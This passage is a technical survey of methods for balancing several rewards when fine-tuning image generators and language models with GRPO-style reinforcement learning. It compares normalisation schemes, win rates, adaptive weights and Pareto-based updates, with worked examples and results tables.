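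The group's standard deviation is only an estimate. For bell-shaped scores, Sun and colleagues calculate that with eight outputs it is on average only 3.5% too low. But individual estimates vary by about 26% around their average, so normalise-then-sum makes the coefficients equal only for the measured spreads, which can differ from the true ones.

### A bound on the noise

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, study language-model agents trained on a single reward and prove a limit on how informative a gradient estimate can be. They treat each reward as an expected score for the output plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the true gradient divided by the typical error of its estimate. For $G$ outputs, it satisfies

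$$\text{SNR} \le \sqrt{G}\; \frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}(r)}}{\sigma_\varepsilon}$$

The paper concludes that noise dominates the estimate when reward variance is low relative to the noise, but the bound as stated is too loose to show this. The reward's variance includes the noise, so the fraction can't fall below 1, and the bound is at least $\sqrt{G}$ even for a reward that is pure noise.

The same proof gives a tighter result. The noise adds nothing to the true gradient, so the standard deviation of the expected scores, $\sigma_\mu$, can replace the total in the numerator:

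$$\text{SNR} \le \sqrt{G}\; \frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_\varepsilon}$$

This version does go to zero when outputs have no real differences, however widely their scores vary.

The theorem uses advantages that are not divided by the spread. Dividing them by a fixed number would scale the gradient and its error equally, so standardising can't improve a prompt's poor signal and can only give that prompt more weight. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate rose from 17% to 38% when training skipped the prompts with the least reward variance. This supports treating low variance as a warning sign when there is a single reward. With several rewards, however, skipping a prompt because its beauty scores barely vary could also discard useful information about lettering.

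### Win rates instead of scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that tightly bunched scores cause reward hacking in image generators. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight generator, with several reward models. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups, and its images degraded sooner. This fits the explanation, but the two reward models also differ in many other ways.

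A narrow group gets advantages as large as a wide group's, because its deviations shrink along with $\sigma$. So although the paper writes the gradient as proportional to $1/\sigma$, narrow groups don't produce enormous updates. Their advantages are large only relative to the original reward gaps.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A judge model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the proportion of the other images it beats:

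$$\text{win rate}_i = \frac{\text{number of images that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

GRPO then standardises these win rates as usual. The same team also turned UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, to separate the effect of comparing images from the effect of using a new judge. The table gives the aesthetic score and results on two tests of whether images match their prompts: UniGenBench, which the paper introduces, and GenEval, shown here as a percentage.

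| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Turning the scores into win rates made the sample images drift less toward darkness, but it accounts for only 12% of Pref-GRPO's lead over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench and 26% on GenEval. Most of the measured gain came from the pairwise judge, although Wang and colleagues call the comparison itself the key to stability.

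The arithmetic also suggests that win rates alone can't solve the problem of narrow gaps. In both of the CLIPScore groups above, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and standardising them gives the same advantages as before. Standardising removes any difference in spread, although Pref-GRPO argues that win rates help by spreading the rewards out. Win rates do limit the influence of a single extreme score, and a judge that compares two images may make fewer mistakes than a scorer that rates one at a time.

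Win rates are also useful when there are several rewards, because they put every reward on the same scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues use them this way in preference pairs. If no images tie and the comparisons are consistent, every reward's win rates have the same spread, which is 0.33 for a group of eight. The number of comparisons makes the rewards slower to compute. With eight images per prompt, computing them took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

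### Majority votes

BalancedDPO goes further and labels preference pairs by a majority vote of the reward models, which keeps only the direction of each comparison.

A vote treats a difference of 0.001 like a difference of 1. Suppose one image has a correctly spelled sign and the other an illegible one, but PickScore and the aesthetic score both very slightly favour the illegible one, so it wins by two votes to one. If the two perceptual scores can't tell the images apart and vote independently at random, this happens in a quarter of such pairs. If they share a bias, it can happen much more often. Voting therefore removes the variance effect completely, but it gives each reward equal influence even when its preference is only noise, and related reward models can still outvote an unrelated one.

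### Keeping the size of the gap

Sun and colleagues take the opposite approach and let wide gaps count for more. They drop the division by the group's standard deviation and raise each deviation from the group mean, $\Delta r_i$, to a power:

$$A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

They then divide by a standard deviation over the batch to keep the scale stable. In the CLIPScore example, the deviations in the wide group are ten times those in the narrow one. The wide group's advantages would also be ten times as large with $\gamma = 0$, and a hundred times as large with $\gamma = 1$.

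The experiments used a weighted combination of HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore as the reward. They compared the method with DanceGRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to image generators. On FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method raised it to 0.67. CLIPScore did not improve under DanceGRPO but rose steadily under the new method. The gain was smaller on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.53 against 0.51). On long prompts from an extended version of UniGenBench, both tuned FLUX models scored below the untuned one. The method changes both the divisor and the power, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

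Applied to a plain sum of rewards, this method would bring back the original imbalance, and the power would make it worse by favouring whichever reward has the widest gaps. A developer could avoid that by dividing each reward's deviations by that reward's own typical spread over the batch:

$$V^{(i)} = \sum_m w_m \frac{r_m^{(i)} - \mu_m}{\bar\sigma_m}$$

This is equivalent to weighting each reward by the inverse of its spread, which the program measures again in every round. The rewards have equal influence on average, but a prompt on which lettering hardly varies produces only a weak signal about lettering. A single misread letter would then do little harm if other prompts in the batch still had real spelling errors. The formula doesn't prevent this harm when a reward's scores are close together on every prompt, because its typical spread is then tiny too.

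## Do weights that change during training do better?

Methods that change the weights during training usually beat fixed weights in the papers that propose them. Two studies also compare them with fixed weights on separately standardised rewards. The gains were small in one study and larger in the other, but the rule with the larger gains gives the rewards the same relative influence as a plain sum does. Some methods give more weight to rewards with large gradients, others to rewards whose scores vary most, and one switches rewards on and off according to the prompt. Several of these rules can give extra weight to a reward that already dominates.

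### Gradient size, conflict and distance from a target

*APEX* gives each reward a priority $\Psi_k$, which is the product of three factors:

$$\Psi_k = \frac{\|g_k\|}{\sum_l \|g_l\|} \times \Big(1 + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l \neq k} \min(0, \cos\phi_{kl})\Big) \times \Big(1 + \max\Big(0, \frac{U_k - \bar R_k}{U_k}\Big)\Big)$$

The first factor is the reward's share of the total gradient length. The second falls below 1 when the reward's gradient opposes others. The third, which *APEX* calls progress need, rises with the distance between the current average score $\bar R_k$ and a target $U_k$. A softmax then turns the priorities into weights that add up to one:

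$$w_k = \frac{e^{\Psi_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\Psi_l/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in all the experiments.

Suppose OCR accuracy has 70% of the total gradient length and three perceptual rewards have 10% each, no gradients conflict, and every need factor is 1.1. The priorities are then 0.77 for OCR accuracy and 0.11 for each of the others. The softmax gives OCR accuracy a weight of 0.39 and each of the others 0.20. This reduces a sevenfold gap in gradient length to less than a twofold gap in weight, but the largest weight still goes to the reward that was already moving the model most. If the standardised rewards are uncorrelated, OCR accuracy accounts for 56% of the variance of the advantage, compared with 25% under equal weights.

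Conflict between gradients reduces the gap. If the OCR gradient has a cosine of −0.5 with each of the other three, and those three don't conflict among themselves, the weights become 0.31 for OCR and 0.23 for each of the others.

The need factor doesn't reliably help the neglected rewards. The table applies the formula to the targets and scores in *APEX*, rescaled as for the hypervolumes.

| Reward | Target | Need factor early in training | Need factor at the final test scores |
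|---|---|---|---|
| OCR accuracy | 0.92 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| PickScore | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| DeQA | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.62 | 1.19 | 1.05 |

OCR accuracy has the highest need factor at both points. The formula divides the remaining distance by the target, and PickScore is never close to zero, so even at the model's starting score the PickScore factor is only 1.10. Dividing by the distance between the starting score and the target would put all the rewards on the same scale.

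A reward's units also affect its weight, even though the advantages are standardised, because *APEX* defines $g_k$ as the gradient of the average raw reward. If the program computes $g_k$ that way, multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its gradient by ten, which raises its weight.

### How much do the changing weights add?

*APEX* tested the three factors by removing one at a time and training for 600 steps. Hypervolume fell by 14.5% without the conflict factor, 12.5% without the gradient factor and 10.3% without the need factor. These losses are modest because hypervolume multiplies four gains together, so a 12.5% drop corresponds to gains that are each about 3% smaller. *APEX* trained each version once and scored it on its training rewards, so some of the difference may be noise.

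The comparison lacks a run with separately standardised rewards and fixed equal weights, which would show how much of the improvement over the fixed sum came from standardising and how much from the changing weights. The version without the gradient factor gives some indication. If no gradients conflict, the need factors in the table would give it weights of 0.33 for OCR accuracy and 0.20 to 0.25 for the others early on, and 0.24 to 0.27 for all four by the end. These weights are close to equal, and this version kept seven eighths of the full method's hypervolume.

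The full method ended with lower OCR accuracy and better perceptual scores than the fixed sum, although its gradient and need factors both tend to favour OCR accuracy. Standardisation is therefore a more likely cause of the shift than the changing weights. When *APEX* kept the changing weights but removed the standardisation, the largest gain over the fixed sum was in OCR accuracy.

The conflict and need factors may matter more for stability. With the gradient factor alone, training looked normal at first, but later there were spikes in both the model's distance from the original and the share of updates that hit the clipping limit. Training with the full method stayed stable.

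### Rewarding a larger hypervolume

Lu and colleagues propose two methods, and the simpler one leaves the balance between rewards alone. The developer sets fixed weights. After each training step, the program tests the model on validation problems and calculates how much the result adds to the hypervolume of the best results so far. That increase, $\Delta HV$, sets a multiplier for the next step's total rewards:

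$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta HV)$$

The multiplier is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. Since it applies to the whole sum, it acts more like a learning rate than a set of weights. Under standard GRPO it should have almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. (If the penalty for leaving the original model is part of the reward, the multiplier still changes that penalty's relative strength.)

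The test used Qwen3-8B on maths problems, with three weightings and three training algorithms. The algorithms were GRPO, REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) and RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The hypervolume method was better on accuracy, length and clarity at once in four of the nine comparisons. In one of the four, which used GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and responses shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. If the multiplier cancels under GRPO, that gap gives some idea of how much two ordinary runs can differ.

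### Favouring rewards that help the others

The second method of Lu and colleagues does change the weights. At each step it calculates an influence score for every reward, which is the dot product of that reward's gradient with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_k = \Big\langle g_k, \sum_l g_l \Big\rangle = \|g_k\|^2 + \sum_{l \neq k} \langle g_k, g_l \rangle$$

It then multiplies the reward's weight by $e^{\eta I_k/\mu}$ and rescales all the weights so they sum to one, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or if following that gradient also improves the other rewards.

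The rule comes from a first-order estimate of the next step. With weights $w_k$, the plain sum of all the average rewards should rise by about $\eta \sum_k w_k I_k$, so shifting weight towards a high $I_k$ should make the sum rise faster. Part of that predicted increase comes from taking a longer step. Among steps of the same length, equal weights already give the step that raises the plain sum fastest.

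The earlier example of gradient conflict shows how the rule can give even more weight to a reward that already dominates. The gradients for OCR accuracy and the aesthetic score had lengths 2 and 0.5, and the cosine between them was −0.5. The influence scores are therefore $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$ for OCR accuracy and $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$ for the aesthetic score. If $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, a value within the range Lu and colleagues searched, each update multiplies the ratio of the OCR weight to the aesthetic weight by 1.45. After ten such updates, OCR accuracy would have 42 times the weight of the aesthetic score.

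In the maths experiments the rule did something more useful. Conciseness quickly fell to a weight of about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy, whose weight kept rising. The model learns to shorten its answers much sooner than it learns to solve more problems, so this shift directed training towards the harder goal. All three rewards were 0 or 1, which removed the problem of mismatched units. (The clarity reward was a crude check for explicit steps, using words such as "first" and "second".)

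Lu and colleagues trained fixed-weight baselines under the same conditions as the gradient method, with a falling learning rate and clipping effectively turned off. Under GRPO, the gradient method matched the best baseline's accuracy of 0.836. Its responses were shorter, averaging 650 tokens compared with 831 to 861 for the baselines, and clearer, scoring 0.98 compared with 0.95 to 0.96. It also reached its best trade-offs in about nine fewer steps.

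The lead nearly disappears against the fixed-weight baselines from the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping. One of those runs, with a weight of 0.25 on accuracy, reached an accuracy of 0.837 and a clarity of 0.97 with 650 tokens. Under REINFORCE, the gradient method was more accurate than the corresponding fixed-weight run (0.802 against 0.778), but its answers were almost twice as long. So the choice of learning rate and clipping had about as much effect as the choice between fixed and changing weights.

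Further tests covered algebra problems, three other model families, and a coding task with rewards for correct and secure database queries. Both methods generally found better trade-offs than the baseline, but they helped little on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a conflict that reweighting can't remove.

### Giving more weight to rewards that vary more

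Separate standardisation treats a difference in spread as something to correct. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, treat it as information. If all the answers to a question earn nearly the same score on one reward, they argue, that reward has little to teach, and the program should listen to a reward that separates the answers. Their method standardises each reward and then weights it by its spread within the group:

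$$A^{(i)} = \sum_m \tilde w_m z_m^{(i)}, \qquad \tilde w_m = \frac{w_m \sigma_m}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

Multiplying a standardised reward by $\sigma_m$ undoes the standardisation. The numerator is exactly the deviation of the plain weighted sum from its group mean, so

$$A^{(i)}_{\text{DVAO}} = A^{(i)}_{\text{GRPO}} \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of that sum. Every output in a group gets its ordinary GRPO advantage multiplied by the same number, so the rewards keep the relative influence they had under sum-then-normalise. With spreads of 0.30 for OCR accuracy and 0.02 for the aesthetic score, the ratio is still 15 to 1, and a change of unit alters it just as before.

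DVAO does change the size of the update for each prompt, using a multiplier that is 1 when the rewards are perfectly correlated and smaller otherwise. The multiplier is 0.45 for the four restaurant signs, where lettering and beauty disagree, so the advantages of 1 and −1 shrink to 0.45 and −0.45. Prompts on which the rewards agree therefore have more influence on training. The second standardisation in *APEX* has the opposite effect.

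Each experiment used two rewards. The maths experiments rewarded accuracy and keeping to a length limit, and the tool-use experiments rewarded correct calls and correct format. The table gives average accuracy and the share of outputs that met the length or format requirement.

| Model and task | Untuned | Sum-then-normalise | Normalise-then-sum | GDPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 25.8% / 90.4% | 39.0% / 96.4% | 38.8% / 96.2% | 13.4% / 97.8% | 42.2% / 99.9% |
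| Qwen3-8B, maths | 33.3% / 94.3% | 46.3% / 98.7% | 45.4% / 98.8% | 14.7% / 99.99% | 47.5% / 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tools | 36.1% / 5.7% | 51.0% / 60.5% | 53.5% / 64.7% | 52.7% / 65.9% | 56.7% / 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tools | 47.8% / 0% | 58.4% / 76.4% | 44.3% / 68.0% | 60.1% / 68.1% | 63.0% / 79.2% |

DVAO has the highest accuracy in every row. Jiang and colleagues also varied the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9 for the two smaller models, and DVAO again gave the best trade-offs, so a badly chosen fixed weight doesn't explain its lead. Rebalancing can't explain it either, since DVAO and sum-then-normalise give the rewards the same relative influence. If the gap isn't noise, it must come from the size of the updates on different prompts.

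The GDPO results also suggest that update size matters. On maths, GDPO fell far below the untuned model, while plain normalise-then-sum did about as well as summing first. GDPO differs from plain normalise-then-sum only in its final step, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. When most groups have no spread, that standard deviation is small and the division greatly enlarges the remaining advantages. That may have destabilised training here, although the same step helped some of the original GDPO runs converge.

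### Spread relative to the mean

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, start from a similar idea. They trained a model to call tools with equal weights and found that the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still climbing. Once a reward has levelled off, they argue, the small differences left in it are mostly noise, and separate standardisation blows that noise up to full size. They therefore weight each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, calculated over the whole batch:

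$$w_m = \frac{CV_m}{\sum_l CV_l}, \qquad CV_m = \frac{\sigma_m}{\mu_m}$$

For a pass-or-fail reward that outputs pass with probability $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It is 3 when 10% of outputs pass, 1 when half do, and 0.33 when 90% do. The coefficient therefore measures progress on such rewards, and weight shifts from goals the model has mastered to goals it still fails. DVAO's weights instead follow the standard deviation, which is the same at a 10% pass rate as at 90%.

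The method can apply these weights to raw rewards before GRPO or to standardised rewards in GDPO. The second option provides the comparison missing from *APEX*, because both runs standardise each reward separately and differ only in their weights. The gradient rule in the table comes from Lu and colleagues. The first two rows give tool-calling accuracy, and the last gives a judge model's score out of 20 for the quality and conciseness of summaries.

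| Experiment | GRPO, equal weights | GRPO, SAW | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, gradient rule | GDPO, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, 1.5B model | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| Tools, 3B model | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| Summaries, 1.5B model | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

Changing weights beat equal weights under GDPO in all three rows, by 0.2 points, 1.0 point and 0.27 on the 20-point scale. The gains are small, and averaging over four evaluations of a trained model doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Changing the weights had a clearer effect on speed, with the format reward reaching its plateau sooner. Under GDPO, all the versions ended at similar levels on both tool-calling rewards. For the summaries, the same judge supplied the training reward and the final score, so the test wouldn't show whether the model had learned to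 exploit the judge.

The coefficient of variation depends on where a reward's zero is, though not on its unit. When a reward can be negative, as correctness can in tool calling, He and colleagues first add a constant to make it positive, and they acknowledge that this constant affects the weights. The problem is worse for reward models trained on human comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary. A PickScore with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.023. Subtracting 20 from every score would raise it to 0.25 without changing any preferences.

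For image rewards, the rule could therefore make the imbalance worse. Suppose OCR accuracy has a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.30, while the aesthetic score has a mean of 5.4 and a spread of 0.02. Suppose also that each spread is the same within groups as over the batch. The coefficients of variation (spread divided by mean) are then 0.5 and 0.0037. With standardised rewards, OCR accuracy would have 135 times the influence of the aesthetic score. With raw rewards, the ratio would be about 2,000, because the spread counts once in the weight and again in the sum. The experiments by He and colleagues covered only language tasks in which both rewards had similar or known ranges.

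### When does spread mean signal?

Giving more weight to rewards with more spread makes sense when the rewards are of the same kind. If 15 of 16 answers pass one pass-or-fail check and eight pass another, the second check provides more information about which answers to imitate. The single failure on the first check might be a grading error.

The case for giving more weight to rewards with a wider spread is weak when the rewards are of different kinds. An aesthetic score with a spread of 0.02 and an OCR reward with a spread of 0.30 aren't measured in the same unit, so the 15-fold difference isn't evidence that the model has more to learn about lettering. A wide spread can also be mostly noise, and Jiang and colleagues note that their method may give extra weight to a badly designed reward whose scores vary at random.

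The standard deviation alone can't separate real differences from scoring errors. To tell them apart, a developer could score slightly altered copies of each image, or check how often the scorer agrees with people on pairs from one group. Equalising is the better choice if an aesthetic scorer ranks the images consistently despite its narrow range, but a low weight makes sense if the ranking changes with every small alteration.

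### Weights that depend on the prompt

A reward that helps with one request can do harm on another. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev with three main rewards. One comes from a model of human preference, and the other two come from a vision-language model that answers checklists of yes-or-no questions about each image. The questions on the faithfulness checklist are about whether the image includes everything requested, and those on the constraint checklist are about whether it is free of things the user didn't want.

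Each reward has a weight of 1, and the program divides each by its standard deviation over the whole batch rather than within each group. A reward that barely varies for a given prompt therefore provides only a weak signal there. The weight of the constraint reward drops to zero unless the prompt calls for strict adherence. A request for a spaceship with no background is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for added scenery. A language model classified the 10,000 training prompts in advance and labelled 3,140 as strict. On a sample of 400 evaluation prompts, people agreed 89.5% of the time with its judgment of whether a prompt was strict.

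A second device deals with reward hacking. After examining 205 failures, Ban and colleagues found that the tuned model often added garbled text or drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They built detectors for both faults. Where a fault is relevant to the prompt and a detector finds it, the program applies a veto:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} \min(z_{\text{pref}},\, 0) & \text{if a detector finds a fault} \\ z_{\text{pref}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

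An image that scores two standard deviations above average on preference but contains garbled text gets zero preference credit. An image with garbled text that scores below average keeps its low score. The detectors never add credit directly, but a veto lowers the group's average, which slightly raises the advantage of the other images. Like the length reward given only to correct answers, the veto makes one reward depend on another, whereas a sum lets them trade off.

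The table gives the share of comparisons in which a judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the tuned model's image to the untuned model's. The team ran every experiment with two preference rewards, PickScore and its own reward model, which was trained on about five million human votes.

| Design choice | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint reward on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
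| Constraint reward on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Detectors added as another reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Detectors used as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Veto applied whether or not the fault is relevant | 55.9% | 57.0% |

Limiting the constraint reward to strict prompts raised the share by 3.7 points with the team's own preference model and 6.1 with PickScore. How the detectors entered the total mattered even more. A detector makes a poor additive reward partly because it rarely finds a fault. If 5% of images have a fault and the program standardises the detector like any other reward, a faulty image loses 4.4 points of reward while a clean one gains 0.2, and a model can avoid the loss by never drawing text.

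But the veto didn't improve the overall result. Training without any detectors gave 64.2% and 58.1%, slightly more than with the veto. The gain came from averaging the parameter changes of the two models, which raised the figures to 66.0% and 62.6%. In blind votes by users of the Arena leaderboard, the averaged model scored 1,202 and the original 1,133, each with a margin of error of about 13 points. Ban and colleagues used one random seed for all the training runs and chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts they report results on. They didn't test the separate standardisation in their four ablations, so its share of the gain is unknown.

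### A moving target, and what it costs

When the weights change, training no longer maximises one fixed total. The guarantee that the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal then cannot be used to predict where training will end, and the weights and the model could in principle keep changing in response to each other without settling. Separate standardisation has the same problem, since it rescales every reward for each prompt and round. Gates avoid part of the problem because they stay the same for a given prompt.

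The available proofs bound the ratio between weights but don't show that training converges. *APEX* proves that with $\tau = 1$ no weight can be more than 7.4 times another, and states that convergence to a Pareto-optimal model remains an open question. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights stays bounded if the sum of the step sizes converges. This bound grows exponentially with the squared size of the gradients, so it may be too loose to be useful in practice.

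The added training time depends mostly on whether a method needs a separate gradient for each reward. He et al. timed the gradient rule with two rewards and found that it made each training step 159% to 189% longer, while their own method added less than 3%. *APEX* keeps the added time below 10% by estimating gradients from only eight images per epoch, which makes the estimates noisier.

Changing the weights during training replaces some of the old settings with new ones. The temperature $\tau$ in *APEX* can greatly affect the weights. In the example with gradient shares of 0.7 and 0.1, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.2 raises the OCR weight from 0.39 to 0.90. The method also needs a target for each reward. Two of the four targets came from models trained on a single reward, which takes extra training runs, and the other two were estimates.

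To test whether the changes over time matter, a developer could average the weights used in an adaptive run and train again with that average held fixed. If the second run does as well, the adaptive method is still useful for finding good weights, but the weights don't need to change during training. None of the four studies of time-varying rules reports this control.

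## What do Pareto-based methods add?

Researchers use Pareto-based methods to find an update that raises every reward at once, to choose which generated images a model learns from, and to train a model that lets users set the trade-off. Only the first use deals directly with gradient conflict. Choosing images by Pareto dominance makes the selection independent of the rewards' scales, but the update that follows often still depends on them. Letting users set the trade-off postpones the decision about weights, and it works well only if training first puts the rewards on a common scale.

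### A step that raises every reward

In the earlier example of gradient conflict, OCR accuracy had a gradient of length 2, the aesthetic score had one of length 0.5, and the cosine between them was −0.5. A step with equal weights raised OCR accuracy by 1.75 per unit of step size and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.125. Other weights raise both. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, finds such weights by looking for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

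$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_k \alpha_k g_k \Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

With two gradients the solution has a simple formula. Unless it falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the weight on the first gradient is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{0.25 + 0.5}{5.25} = \frac{1}{7}$$

With weights of 1/7 for OCR accuracy and 6/7 for the aesthetic score, both rewards rise by 0.143 per unit of step size. The aesthetic score no longer falls, but OCR accuracy improves at about one-twelfth of its previous rate.

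The method works because of a property of the shortest average, $d$. Moving $d$ slightly towards any gradient $g_k$ gives another weighted average, which can't be shorter. That is possible only if $d \cdot (g_k - d) \ge 0$, so

$$d \cdot g_k \ge \|d\|^2 \quad \text{for every } k$$

A small step along $d$ therefore raises every reward to first order, unless $d$ is zero. If $d$ is zero, no direction raises all the rewards, and the algorithm stops. It can stop at any such trade-off, depending on where training started, and the developer cannot choose which one.

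The shortest average also gives more weight to short gradients. If one reward has almost no gradient on a batch, it gets nearly all the weight and the update shrinks to almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues' method, MARBLE, therefore divides each gradient by its length before solving for the weights. In the example, each weight becomes one half, and the update points midway between the two gradients. The program then multiplies the update by the average length of the original gradients, here 1.25. OCR accuracy rises by 0.625 and the aesthetic score by 0.156. When Zhao and colleagues stopped normalising the gradients, training failed because the weights became degenerate or unstable.

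### How MARBLE avoids computing five gradients at every step

Five rewards would normally need five backward passes through the network at each step, plus one for the penalty on leaving the original model. MARBLE avoids most of them by using a feature of the DiffusionNFT loss. To compute this loss, the program adds noise to a finished image and asks the model for the velocity that connects the image and the noise. It knows the true velocity $v$, because it added the noise itself. For an image with advantage $A$, the loss is

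$$\ell = c\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-c)\,\|v^- - v\|^2, \qquad c = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{A}{10}$$

Here $v^+$ is a small step from the old model's prediction towards the current model's, and $v^-$ is an equal step in the opposite direction. A high advantage gives the first term more weight, which pulls the current prediction towards $v$ and makes similar images more likely. A low advantage pushes the prediction away from $v$. At the start of a round, the gradient is proportional to $A$, so the two terms cancel when the advantage is zero.

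Because $c$ is a linear function of the advantage, one backward pass with the weighted average of the five advantages gives the same gradient as five separate passes combined with those weights. MARBLE uses this shortcut for most of its steps:

1. For each prompt, the program standardises each reward separately.
2. Every tenth step, it computes all five gradients, normalises them and solves for the weights $\alpha$.
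3. It smooths the weights, keeping 70% of the previous value and adding 30% of the new one.
4. For the next nine steps, it reuses the smoothed weights to combine the advantages and makes a single backward pass for the rewards.

Training ran at 0.97 times the speed of the weighted-sum baseline with reuse, and at 0.56 times when solving at every step. Both versions needed 67 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 59 GB for the baseline.

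### What do the gradient weights contribute?

The ablations separate the effect of the solved weights from the effect of standardising each reward. The first row below is the plain weighted sum from the main comparison, and the second standardises each reward but keeps all five weights at 0.2.

| Version | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.300 | 6.15 |
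| Standardised, weights fixed at 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.346 | 6.55 |
| Weights solved at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.301 | 5.89 |
| Solved every 5 steps | 0.92 | 0.96 | 22.51 | 0.350 | 6.56 |
| Solved every 10 steps | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.355 | 6.59 |
| Solved every 20 steps | 0.92 | 0.93 | 21.97 | 0.332 | 6.31 |
| Every 10 steps, little smoothing | 0.86 | 0.80 | 21.52 | 0.292 | 5.84 |

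Standardising alone accounts for most of the gain in PickScore, HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score. The solved weights mainly help GenEval and OCR accuracy. Solving for new weights at every step, the version closest to the theory, gave worse perceptual scores than fixed weights. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise, since each solution depends on a single mini-batch. With little smoothing (10% of the old value and 90% of the new), MARBLE scored no higher than fixed weights on any of these measures. The developer chooses an interval and a smoothing rate instead of five weights, and poor choices lower the scores by more than the adaptive weights raise them.

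Zhao and colleagues also doubled the weights of OCR accuracy and GenEval in the plain sum, which lowered PickScore further, to 21.06. Those two rewards were already doing well under the plain sum, so this experiment doesn't show that tuning the weights would fail.

During training, GenEval's weight often rose to about 0.3, while HPSv2's mostly stayed below 0.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weights partly reflect how hard each reward is to improve. But the solver uses only the directions of the gradients, and those could produce the same pattern. Suppose the gradients of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore have cosines of 0.5 with one another, and every other pair is at right angles. The shortest weighted average of the five gradients then gives GenEval and OCR accuracy weights of 0.29 each and the other three 0.14 each. If this explanation is right, MARBLE corrects for the similarity of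 three of its five rewards, which standardising each reward separately does not do.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The inequality for $d$ applies to a very small step along exact gradients. MARBLE estimates its gradients from mini-batches and passes the result to AdamW, a version of Adam, which changes the step's direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the solved direction opposed none of the rewards, but this follows from the algebra because they checked the direction against the same gradients they used to compute it. A test on fresh images would show how well the benefit carries over to them.

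The guarantee also doesn't apply to the nine steps out of ten that reuse old weights. On those steps, MARBLE applies weights computed from normalised gradients to unnormalised ones. In the two-reward example, that means weights of one half on gradients of length 2 and 0.5, which is the equal-weight step that lowers the aesthetic score. With exactly two rewards, the weights are always equal, because the shortest average of two unit-length gradients has equal weights whatever the angle between them. The steps that reuse weights therefore amount to normalise-then-sum with equal weights.

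### Learning only from images on the front

The Pareto idea can also decide which images to learn from. Suppose a generator draws five images for one prompt:

| Image | Legibility | Aesthetic score | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.2 | None |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | None |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5.3 | Image 2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5.6 | None |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.4 | Images 2 and 4 |

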